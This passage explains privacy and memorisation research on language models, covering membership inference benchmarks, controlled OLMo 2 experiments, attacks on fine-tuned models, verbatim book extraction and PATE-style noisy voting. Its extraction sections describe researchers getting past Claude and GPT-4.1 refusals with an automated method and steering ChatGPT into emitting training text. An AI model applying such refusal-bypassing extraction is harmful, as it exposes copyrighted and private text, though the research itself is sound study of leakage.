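Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight published benchmarks using classifiers that never query the model. Some classifiers looked for dates in the text, and others learned which words were more common in the texts used for training. On all eight benchmarks, these classifiers did better than the best reported attack.

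| Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | Classifier that never queries the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events before 2017, and after 2022 | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books that GPT-3 had memorized, and books from 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific papers from before March 2023, and from that month | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
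| Scientific papers from February 2023, and from March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In the third test, the classifier guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later. Even papers from consecutive months differed in ways that hinted at their dates. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to mention it as papers from February. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that the attacks work, though these results don't prove that the attacks fail.

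*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) still includes a test that separates scientific papers by date. An attack that samples continuations had an AUC of 0.815 on that test. The same attack had an AUC of 0.543 on a set of Wikipedia articles designed to minimise differences in date, where the plain loss score fell below chance. The two tests used different models and texts, so dates may not explain the whole gap.

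Duan and colleagues avoided the confound by using the Pile, a public text collection with a test portion set aside by its creators. They ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which were trained on the rest of the Pile. Nearly every AUC was below 0.6, except on computer code. The best attack on the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.558 on the Pile as a whole.

They suggested two reasons. One is that pre-training uses so much text, and repeats it so little, that the model memorizes little about any one document. The other is that non-members overlap heavily with members. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training data.

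Newer benchmarks are designed to remove the confound in other ways. *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a version of a model saved partway through training on shuffled data. Text used before that point is member text and text used after it is non-member text, so the two differ only by chance. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members on quality, date and vocabulary.

### Tests with many reference models

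Duan and colleagues' results left open whether the models leaked very little or the attacks were too weak. Their best reference model was a poor comparison because it had been trained on different data from the target model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore tested LiRA under nearly ideal conditions in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack.

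LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. When the models made one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, its highest AUC was 0.699, and its AUC against the largest model was 0.553. The attack worked better when models trained on the same text more than once. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full training set, but 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Against another model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes.

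Even among the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be members of the training set, only 713 were members. Random picks would have yielded about 500. None of the 713 was practical to extract, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. An attacker can therefore infer that a model trained on a text even when the model is unlikely to repeat it.

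### A controlled test on OLMo 2

In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single exposure directly. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes its training data, the order in which the model processed them, and versions saved along the way. This made it possible to repeat part of the training with a few documents changed:

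1. Collect 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real text. The two in each pair have the same kind of source, similar length and similar difficulty, meaning the model's loss before this part of the training.
2. Flip a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.
3. Repeat the official 50-billion-token stage that follows pre-training, with the same data in the same order, but put the inserted documents in place of 0.135 percent of the text.
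4. Compare the result with the institute's own model, a twin that differs only in not having trained on the inserted documents.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs whose inserted document appeared once. The researchers had searched the earlier training data for overlaps of 40 words or more to make sure the documents were new to the model.

Inserting a document made each of its tokens about 2 percent more probable, relative to its held-out partner. The effect went in the expected direction in 85.4 percent of pairs, so a single exposure does have a measurable effect, but it is rarely enough to identify a document. Even with the held-out partner as a reference, the attack found only 3.8 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If one document in 500 were a member, more than 99 of every 100 documents the attack flagged would be non-members.

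How well an attack does depends heavily on the reference model, and real attackers can't get the best one.

| Reference model | Who could have it | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect use of a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone who can get token probabilities | 0.519 for loss, 0.566 for the best score | – |
| The version saved before the final stage | Anyone, if the developer releases it | 0.603 | 87 |
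| A model retrained on the same data in another order | Someone with the recipe, the data and the computing power | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | No real attacker | 0.767 | 13 |

The retrained model did almost as well as the twin, but the institute had trained it too, on exactly the same data. An attacker who had to reconstruct the data from a published description would probably do worse. If the training data were secret, the attacker would have no such description to work from.

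Attacks that didn't use a reference model mostly measured how difficult the texts were. Banaei and colleagues report that Min-K%, one such attack, had an average AUC of 0.66 on *OLMo-Detect*, which doesn't match texts on difficulty. Its AUC was 0.527 in their own test, which does match them.

Some documents were much easier to identify as members than others. An attacker who knows a document's kind, and has non-members of the same kind, can set a separate threshold for each kind. With the twin as reference, this raised the share of members found from 3.8 to 16.5 percent. The share was 52 percent for posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, and 5.5 percent for scientific papers. Also adjusting each score for its estimated noise raised the overall share to 31.4 percent. Clinical notes may be more like the posts than the papers, but the study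 didn't include any.

An attacker who compares a document with the wrong non-members could mistake training on similar documents for training on that document. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also became more probable, by 0.042 in log-probability per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Insertion itself added less for papers, 0.023 per token.

#### Collections, repetition and forgetting

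It is much easier to detect training on a whole collection than on a single document, because small differences add up over many documents, just as they do over many replies from one prompt. With the twin as reference and 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. But the documents being compared must be well matched. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that were not in the training data with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time.

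Repeated documents are also easier to identify. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, at least up to 32. For scientific papers, the share identified at a false-positive rate of 1 percent rose from 6 percent with one copy to 14 percent with two, 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight. These figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs.

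The trace fades as training continues. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end, while those inserted late kept 82 percent. The early documents initially had a larger effect because the model's weights were changing faster then, so the two groups ended up about equally detectable. Later training to follow instructions and solve problems left 89 percent of the average effect, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

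### When a close copy was in the training data

Web text contains many near-duplicates, such as a news agency's story that several papers print with small edits. Most membership tests compare a model trained on a record with one trained on neither the record nor anything like it. They don't cover the case where a model trained on a close copy but not on the record itself, which may happen in practice.

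In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations of whether a record was in the training data and whether close copies of it were. They fine-tuned versions of Pythia-2.8B on news articles and set a LiRA attack's thresholds so that it would wrongly flag an article as present 1 percent of the time when neither the article nor a close copy was there. When the article was absent but a close copy was present, the attack wrongly flagged it 99.7 percent of the time. A simpler attack with one threshold for all articles wrongly flagged 61 percent of such articles.

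Removing duplicates before training didn't prevent false positives. Liu and colleagues ran a standard program that deletes texts above a set level of overlap, then retrained the model. A loss-based attack with thresholds meant to allow 5 percent false positives still wrongly flagged at least 92 percent of the articles that were absent from the training data but had copies there that the program missed. When the related articles were complete rewrites with the same meaning, the attack wrongly flagged only 10 percent, so shared wording caused most of the errors.

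In an earlier, apparently conflicting result, Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in a member record, and the attacks classified the altered version as a non-member, often more confidently than they did a true non-member. The results probably differ because these substitutions were words to which the model assigned low probability, which raises the loss, whereas an edited news story reads as naturally as the original.

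Whether these errors matter depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose Ana's March note repeats most of her February note, and the hospital trained only on the February one. If an attack identifies the March note as a member, the result is wrong about that record but correctly shows that the model trained on Ana's medical history, which is what matters for her privacy. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an attack detected whether close copies were present with an AUC of 0.98. But in a copyright dispute over one specific version, the same result could be a false accusation.

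Near-duplicates can also undermine a split ensemble, because Ana's two notes may go to different component models.

### Fine-tuned models are much more exposed

Fine-tuning datasets are small, and training often passes over them several times. Many organisations start from a model that anyone can download, so the attacker may also have an excellent reference model. Comparing it with the fine-tuned model isolates what the private data changed.

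Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use this comparison in an attack called EZ-MIA. It looks only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top choice is wrong. Suppose the model expects "asthma" where Ana's note has "sarcoidosis". Fine-tuning on the note may still have raised the probability of "sarcoidosis" from 0.02 to 0.20. If the model had already given the right word a probability of 0.95, training would have had little left to change. The attack adds up the increases in log-probability at these positions and divides them by the decreases:

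$$\text{EZ}(x) = \frac{\text{sum of increases}}{\text{sum of decreases}}$$

A high ratio suggests a member. The attack runs each model once on the text and needs no training of its own.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages, the same number as the hospital's notes, and tested them against 10,000 others from the same source. The method of fine-tuning made a large difference. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, while LoRA, a cheaper method, leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On news articles, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the attack found the following shares of members:

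| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, the attack found 54 percent of members after only one pass over the data, so repetition doesn't explain all of its success. LoRA's protection weakened as models grew and also depended on the data. On another news collection, the attack found 47 percent of members with Llama 2. The experiments used only one LoRA configuration.

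EZ-MIA needs the probability of every token in a text the attacker supplies, so the hospital can block it by returning only the text of replies. The attacker could then use the method in Chen, Ma and colleagues' *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026). Another language model writes four multiple-choice questions about a record, and the attacker asks the target model to answer them. If it gets at least two right, the method concludes that the record was in the training data. The average AUC across six fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, was 0.873. On synthetic medical records, the average was 0.815 without GPT-4o, which OpenAI's rules prevented the researchers from fine-tuning on those records.

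That cutoff is too loose to support an accusation. If each question has four options, a model with no information about a record will get at least two right 26 percent of the time by chance. Requiring four correct answers would reduce this to 0.4 percent. An attacker could write more questions about Ana's note to be more certain.

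## Training text extracted from deployed models

Without a developer's training data, outsiders can't run the controlled comparisons that membership scores require, but they can still check whether the model reproduces long passages of existing text. If it writes one out almost word for word, and the prompt didn't contain it, the model almost certainly trained on a copy.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum match length as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence, while a shorter one could be a common phrase.

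### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim sequences of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had only black-box access to the model, and some of the sequences they recovered were rare or sensitive (*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

Chatbots are harder targets because developers train them to converse, so they tend not to continue text that a user pastes in. In the 2023 paper *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues used prompts unrelated to the training text to make ChatGPT depart from its usual behaviour and output that text. They had no access to OpenAI's data, so they compared the outputs with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used, and counted only exact matches of 50 tokens or more. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.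 Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had memorized in earlier training.

All these checks require the original text. An outsider wouldn't have it, so they might not be able to tell whether a plausible patient note from the hospital's model was real or invented.

### Thirteen books and four commercial models

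Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen whole books from four commercial models, all of which their developers have since replaced. They published the results in January 2026 as *Extracting books from production language models*. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, was already known to have memorized most of the thirteen heavily, so the results don't indicate how much of an average book an attacker could recover.

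In the first phase, the researchers gave a model a short opening passage and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used an automated method of getting past refusals, with a limit of 10,000 attempts per book. If the reply loosely resembled the book's next lines, they moved to the second phase and asked the model to continue, often hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused or announced the end, or when they reached a set limit on requests.

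An exact comparison would be too strict for such long outputs, because one changed comma would break a match. The researchers measured near-verbatim recall instead:

1. Find the runs of words that the book and the output share, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if no more than ten words separate them, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
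4. Divide the number of matching words by the number of words in the book.

Words in the gaps don't count, and neither do passages that the model produced out of order, so the measure tends to understate what the model reproduced. These are the shares recovered for five of the books:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
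| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |

The *Harry Potter* figures are the paper's headline results, and its appendix gives values up to 3.5 points lower. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Extracting *Harry Potter* cost about $120 with Claude and $2.44 with Gemini. Gemini's longest near-verbatim passage was 9,070 words. The 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok was still about 3,700 words.

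The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, so the table doesn't rank the models.

The negative control for this procedure was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained. None of the models got past the first phase. One book is too few to detect a low rate of false positives, but the 100-word minimum already makes coincidental matches implausible.

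That minimum suits a study meant to prove that a model was trained on a text, but it would be a poor measure of privacy. If a model wrote out Ana's name, date of birth and diagnosis in a single sentence shorter than the minimum, the near-verbatim recall measured for her would be zero.

### Extraction risk as a probability

Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate how likely it is to produce a passage instead of waiting for the passage to appear. The usual test for discoverable memorization is cruder and checks only whether the model's greedy continuation exactly matches the next 50 or so tokens of the training text.

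Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, show how much this test can miss. They gave Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so the test would record a failure. But under ordinary sampling, the model had a 14.3 percent chance of producing the exact text, and a 35.8 percent chance of producing either the exact text or one of two slightly altered versions.

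The full near-verbatim risk is the total probability of every continuation that is close enough to the true one. If *y* is the true continuation, *p* is the prompt and the tolerance is *m* edits, then

$$R_m(y) = \sum_{v:\ \text{edits}(v,\,y)\,\le\, m} q(v \mid p)$$

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Computing this sum directly is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² sequences differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two positions. Sampling is slow too, since a reliable estimate of a risk of 0.1 percent takes about 100,000 samples.

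Their alternative is a modified beam search, which follows only the most promising continuations:

1. Start from the prompt and extend it with each of the 40 most likely next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations and discard the rest.
3. Extend each of these in the same way, and repeat until the continuations reach full length.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the finished continuations that are within the allowed number of edits.

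The search computes the exact probability of each continuation it finds. Any it misses could only increase the total, so the result is a guaranteed lower bound. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. On Wikipedia text, this method classed 2.57 percent of sequences as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42 percent when only exact matches counted. Both figures use a minimum probability of 0.1 percent. For some sequences, the exact text had no chance of appearing, but the chance of a near-verbatim copy was above 85 percent.

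A small probability can matter if an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose the hospital's fine-tuned model has a 0.1 percent chance of completing Ana's note from its first line. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and 95 percent after 3,000. The hospital could use the model's weights to estimate this risk for each of its 10,000 notes, but someone who sees only the replies could not.

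### Memorized text and predictable text

To separate memorization from predictability, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on training text and on similar text written after the model's training (*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*). They tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, using greedy decoding.

| Length of continuation | Training text reproduced | False-positive rate from newer text |
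|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

False positives could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction for the short continuations. The 50-token false-positive rate of 0.04 percent is probably too high, because it comes from a single match that turned out to be in the training data. But all the comparison passages are newer than the training text, a mismatch that also made many membership benchmarks unreliable. If newer articles are harder to predict, the 10-token test could have more false positives than the table shows.

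The researchers also set memorization thresholds for individual books when testing Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each book with one that the same author published after the model was trained. After removing the later book's quotations of older works, they took the highest probability of any remaining 50-token passage as the threshold. They counted passages of the earlier book that exceeded it as memorized.

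By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*. The threshold is the highest value found in a single comparison book, so it has no guaranteed error rate. Still, 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded a threshold 100,000 times higher.

Most of this memorized text would never appear in practice. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, an attacker would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95 percent chance of seeing a passage with that probability. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to recover 12.3 percent of the book exactly, or 18.7 percent near-verbatim. The researchers therefore propose calling text extractably memorized only if it passes the comparison and an attacker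 could realistically obtain it.

### The dispute over what extraction proves

Some researchers argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, because models can complete real passages word for word even when those passages were not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the studies behind this argument overlooked near-duplicates, so the models may have trained on slightly different copies of the supposedly new text. They also object to comparing extraction to a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually type anything. They argue that extraction should be judged by how many tries a passage takes compared with similar text the model has never trained on.

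The opposite error is to count too much as extraction. The main recent dispute is over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), in which Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of books outside the fine-tuning data and reported recovering up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

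The percentages come from a generous measure. For each excerpt of a few hundred words, the researchers generated 100 replies and looked for any run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book. They removed five-word runs already in the prompt, then calculated what share of the book's words the remaining runs covered.

In September 2026, Cooper accepted that the long passages were genuinely extracted but called this measure invalid. Cooper co-wrote the study of commercial models and both papers on extraction probabilities, so the same researcher contributed to much of the evidence on both sides of the argument.

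One objection is that five words are far too few. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the reported coverage was 20 to 51 percent even though no reply contained more than 20 consecutive words from its own excerpt.

The summaries may also give away the answers. If a summary of Ana's note mentions that in March her doctors chose prednisone to treat sarcoidosis, a model could write "was started on prednisone for sarcoidosis" and match six words of the real note without having trained on it. The filter wouldn't remove this match because the prompt doesn't contain that exact phrase.

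Cooper also wanted the whole procedure repeated on books published after the models' training. A revised version of the paper, from November 2026, uses a different control. Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with replies the models had written for unrelated books, and found average coverage of 11.1 percent. In the main experiments, average coverage was 35.2 percent when the fine-tuning used other books by the same author, and 48.5 percent when it used books by a different author.

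The control result makes it unlikely that chance explains most of the coverage, but it doesn't measure leakage from the summaries, because the control replies came from summaries of other books. The revised paper also reports that the overlap between a summary and its excerpt barely predicts the longest match. This is better evidence that the models memorized the long passages, which Cooper had already accepted, than that they memorized the short ones. The models clearly memorized parts of these books, but the coverage figures don't reliably show how much.

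Even if the matches covered nearly all of a book, a reader could not necessarily obtain the book from them. Cooper points out that the matches are scattered over thousands of replies, and that putting them in order requires a copy of the original. He estimates that generating the GPT-4o replies for all the books cost about $11,500. A model may have memorized a book even if its outputs could not replace a purchased copy.

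A genuine match also doesn't show where the model got the text. Popular books appear online in excerpts, and Liu and colleagues found that more popular books had higher coverage. They searched two web collections of roughly four trillion tokens each for the longest extracted passages. Even when they ignored case and punctuation, about 13 percent of passages longer than 150 words were missing from both. This suggests the models had trained on fuller copies, but the collections don't include everything on the web. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the passages they extracted were in the training data, except where they recovered nearly a whole book.

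### Failed attempts at extraction

GPT-4.1 scored low in the book experiments partly because it generally refused to continue past the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried refused requests, they recovered memorized passages that the earlier attempts had missed.

Training a model to follow instructions can also hide what it has memorized. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the original version of Llama 3.1 405B had a coverage score of 92 percent and reproduced up to 2,680 words. The version trained to follow instructions scored between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, but fine-tuning raised its score to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. The five-word measure inflates all these scores, but that can't easily explain such a large fall and recovery.

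A failed attempt to extract a text therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized it, much less that the model wasn't trained on it. If the hospital asked its model for Ana's note and the model refused, another prompt might still produce the note.

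## What theory says about combining the outputs of several models

Averaging the outputs of several models can hide a private record or expose it more clearly, depending on how many of the models were trained on it. If only one was, the others dilute the record's effect on the average, but if all were, averaging cancels the random variation that would obscure it. Averaging or voting can guarantee privacy only if the operator also adds noise.

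### Averaging fifty models

Suppose the hospital splits its patient records among 50 copies of a model instead of five. An attacker asks a question that Ana's note would help to answer, and looks at the probability of the right answer. That probability is 0.95 on average for a copy with her note and 0.75 for a copy without it. It also varies for unrelated reasons, such as which other records a copy received, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.1. An attacker who sees one copy's output is therefore looking for a shift of 0.20, or two standard deviations.

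If the copies vary independently, their variations partly cancel in an average. The average of *n* outputs has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where *s* is that of one output. If *k* of the copies have the note, and the note shifts each one's output by Δ, the average shifts by $k\Delta/n$. Measured in standard deviations, the signal is

$$\frac{k\Delta/n}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{s}$$

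The last column below assumes that the variation follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true because a probability can't exceed 1.

| Who has Ana's note | Shift | Standard deviation | Signal | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 14% |
| One of 50 copies (split ensemble) | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.28 | 0.25% |
| All 50 copies (shared-data ensemble) | 0.20 | 0.014 | 14 | Nearly 100% |

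The attack does little better than guessing against the split ensemble, but almost always succeeds against the shared-data ensemble. Averaging *n* copies neither helps nor hurts Ana when the number that have her note, *k*, equals the square root of *n*, so with 50 copies it helps her only if fewer than about seven have the note. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu, 2021) found in experiments on image classifiers that averaging widened the gap between member and non-member records, which agrees with the calculation for shared data.

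Real copies don't vary independently. A hard question, for example, lowers all their probabilities together. If any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With ρ = 0.3 this comes to 0.056, and adding more copies can't bring it below 0.055. The signal falls to 0.07 for the split ensemble and 3.6 for the shared-data one, which protects Ana in both cases unless the attacker can remove the variation the models have in common. An attacker can estimate that variation with a reference model, as in the membership attacks on trained models. Subtracting it perfectly would leave less variation than in the independent case, and the signals would rise to 0.34 and 17.

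### When the attacker knows the other outputs

Dilution works only while the attacker is uncertain about the other 49 outputs. Suppose they average 0.75. The ensemble's average is then 0.754 if the last copy gives 0.95, and 0.750 if it gives 0.75. An attacker who knows the 49 outputs can subtract them and recover the last one exactly, which brings the signal back to two standard deviations. An attacker who also knows what that copy would output without Ana's note can be certain the note was included, because nothing else would explain a difference of 0.004.

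An attacker doesn't always need to know the individual outputs. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer who receives a regular count of how many employees are being treated for cancer. If the count goes up on the day someone joins the company, the employer can guess that the new employee is being treated. Similarly, an attacker could ask the hospital's service the same question the day before Ana's admission and the day after. If nothing else has changed and the copies are deterministic, the other 49 outputs cancel out when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other.

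An attacker who already knows some of the outputs gets a stronger signal. If the attacker is uncertain about *h* outputs, including that of Ana's copy, the signal is $2/\sqrt{h}$. Knowing 40 of the 50 outputs raises it from 0.28 to 0.63.

Some researchers have tried to base a privacy guarantee on the attacker's uncertainty. In *noiseless privacy*, the operator releases an exact total and relies on the values the attacker doesn't know to hide each individual value. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (Grining and Klonowski, 2016) calculates how much protection this gives, but only with limits on the share of values the attacker knows and on how many values depend on one another. The paper contrasts a country's average income, which reveals practically nothing about one resident, with the average income of a small community. A set of fifty model outputs is more like the small community. Differential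 privacy needs no such limits and still holds if the attacker knows every record but one.

Attacks on published statistics are also a reason for caution. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) inferred individuals' attributes from aggregate figures based on US census data. They concluded that aggregation alone doesn't protect privacy, even when an organisation releases relatively few figures.

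### How one vote can decide the answer

A vote reveals less than an average because only the winner appears. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) argues informally that if models train on separate data and most of them make the same prediction, that prediction shouldn't depend on any particular piece of the data. When 45 of the hospital's copies predict prednisone and five predict methotrexate, no single note could have changed the winner.

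The argument fails when the vote is close. Suppose the other 49 copies split 25 to 24 in favour of prednisone, and the hospital settles ties alphabetically. If Ana's copy votes for prednisone, prednisone wins by 26 to 24. If her note changes that vote to methotrexate, the copies tie at 25 each and methotrexate wins. An attacker who knows the other votes can infer her copy's vote from the answer.

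Even if the hospital refuses to answer when the vote is close, a single vote can still change the output. For example, if it answers only when at least 40 copies agree, one vote can decide whether it answers or refuses.

Adding noise to the votes solves this. According to Dwork and Feldman's *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018), researchers first studied how to combine the predictions of non-private models privately in 2014. The best-known method is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It answers a question as follows:

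1. Divide the private records into separate sets and train one component model, or "teacher", on each.
2. Let every component model vote for one option, and count the votes.
3. Add an independent random number to each count.
4. Release only the option with the highest noisy count.

The random numbers come from a Laplace distribution with scale *b* = 10. They can be positive or negative, their average size is ten votes, and larger values are exponentially rarer.

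The guarantee follows from two facts. First, each record is in only one set, so adding or removing it can change at most one vote, which lowers one count by one and raises another by one. Second, when a count shifts by one, Laplace noise of scale *b* changes the probability of any noisy value by a factor of at most $e^{1/b}$. Two counts can shift, so the total factor is at most $e^{2/b}$, and ε = 2/*b*. With *b* = 10, each answer has ε = 0.2, so Ana's note can change the probability of any answer by at most 22 percent. This holds for every question, even if the attacker knows all the other votes, and however strongly her note affects its own copy.

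An average can have the same kind of protection. A single record can move the average of 50 probabilities by at most 1/50, or 0.02, so Laplace noise of scale 0.1 gives ε = 0.2. The calculation has to use 0.02 rather than the 0.004 effect of Ana's record, because the guarantee must also cover records with larger effects.

#### Wrong answers

Noise sometimes makes the wrong option win. If the true winner leads option *j* by $m_j$ votes, Papernot and colleagues' bound is

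$$\Pr[\text{wrong winner}] \;\le\; \sum_{j} \frac{2 + m_j/b}{4\,e^{m_j/b}}$$

where the sum covers all the losing options. With only two options, the bound is the exact probability. At 45 votes to 5, a margin of 40, it is 0.027. At 26 to 24, a margin of 2, it is 0.45, so the answer is close to a coin toss. That is useless to a doctor, but it also conceals which way Ana's copy voted.

Adding more models makes it much less likely that noise will change the winner of the vote. If 250 models voted with the same 90 percent agreement, the margin would be 200 votes, and noise of scale 10 would produce a wrong winner about once in 90 million answers. But each model would have a fifth as many records to learn from. In Papernot and colleagues' test on images of handwritten digits, a model trained on all the data was 99.2 percent accurate. When they divided the data among 250 models, each was right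 about 84 percent of the time on average, and the noisy vote was right 93 percent of the time.

### Why strong agreement costs less privacy

The value ε = 0.2 is the worst case for any vote. The actual leak depends on the margin, which determines how far Ana's note can move the probabilities. The table assumes noise of scale 10 and shows what happens when her copy switches its vote from the leading option to the other one.

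| Vote before and after the switch | Probability that the other option wins | How far an answer can move the attacker's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 45–5 to 44–6 | 2.7% to 3.2% | 0.5% if the leading option wins, 18% if the other does |
| 26–24 to 25–25 | 45% to 50% | About 10% if the leading option wins, 11% if the other does |

When the models strongly agree, the answer is nearly always the leading option, so the attacker learns almost nothing from it. An answer from the close vote provides about 12 times as much evidence on average.

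Plain ε doesn't reflect most of this difference, because it depends on the most revealing answer, however rare, and 18 percent is worse than 11. Data-dependent accounting considers how likely each answer is and allows the small failure probability δ. Papernot and colleagues proved a bound on the privacy loss that approaches zero as a wrong winner becomes less likely. With noise of scale 10, the bound applies only if the probability of a wrong winner is below 0.4502. For a 26 to 24 vote, that probability is 0.4503, just over the limit, so the hospital must count the worst-case privacy loss.

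In *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that stronger agreement lowers the leakage. Their result holds for Laplace, Gaussian and other common types of noise, and assumes an attacker who knows all the records but one. They measure leakage as the logarithm of the greatest factor by which an answer can improve the attacker's chance of guessing anything about the unknown record. It is highest when the known votes are spread evenly over the options and lowest when they are unanimous. In their examples, which have four options and noise of scale 10, the leakage was 0.085 when the known votes were split 4, 3, 2 and 1, and at most 0.00105 when they were split 90, 5, 5 and 0.

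A privacy loss calculated from the data is itself private information. If the hospital announced that a day's questions had used very little of the privacy budget, it would reveal that the copies had agreed, and a single record might have determined whether they did. Papernot and colleagues proposed adding noise to the reported loss, but they calculated their published values of ε without this step.

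#### Declining to answer close votes

Close votes are expensive and often wrong, so an operator has two reasons not to answer them. The follow-up paper, Papernot, Song and colleagues' *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), describes a way to decline them without the leak from an exact threshold:

1. Add noise to the highest vote count and compare it with a threshold, typically 60 to 80 percent of the number of component models.
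2. If the noisy count is below the threshold, give no answer.
3. Otherwise, add fresh and usually smaller noise to every count and release the winner.

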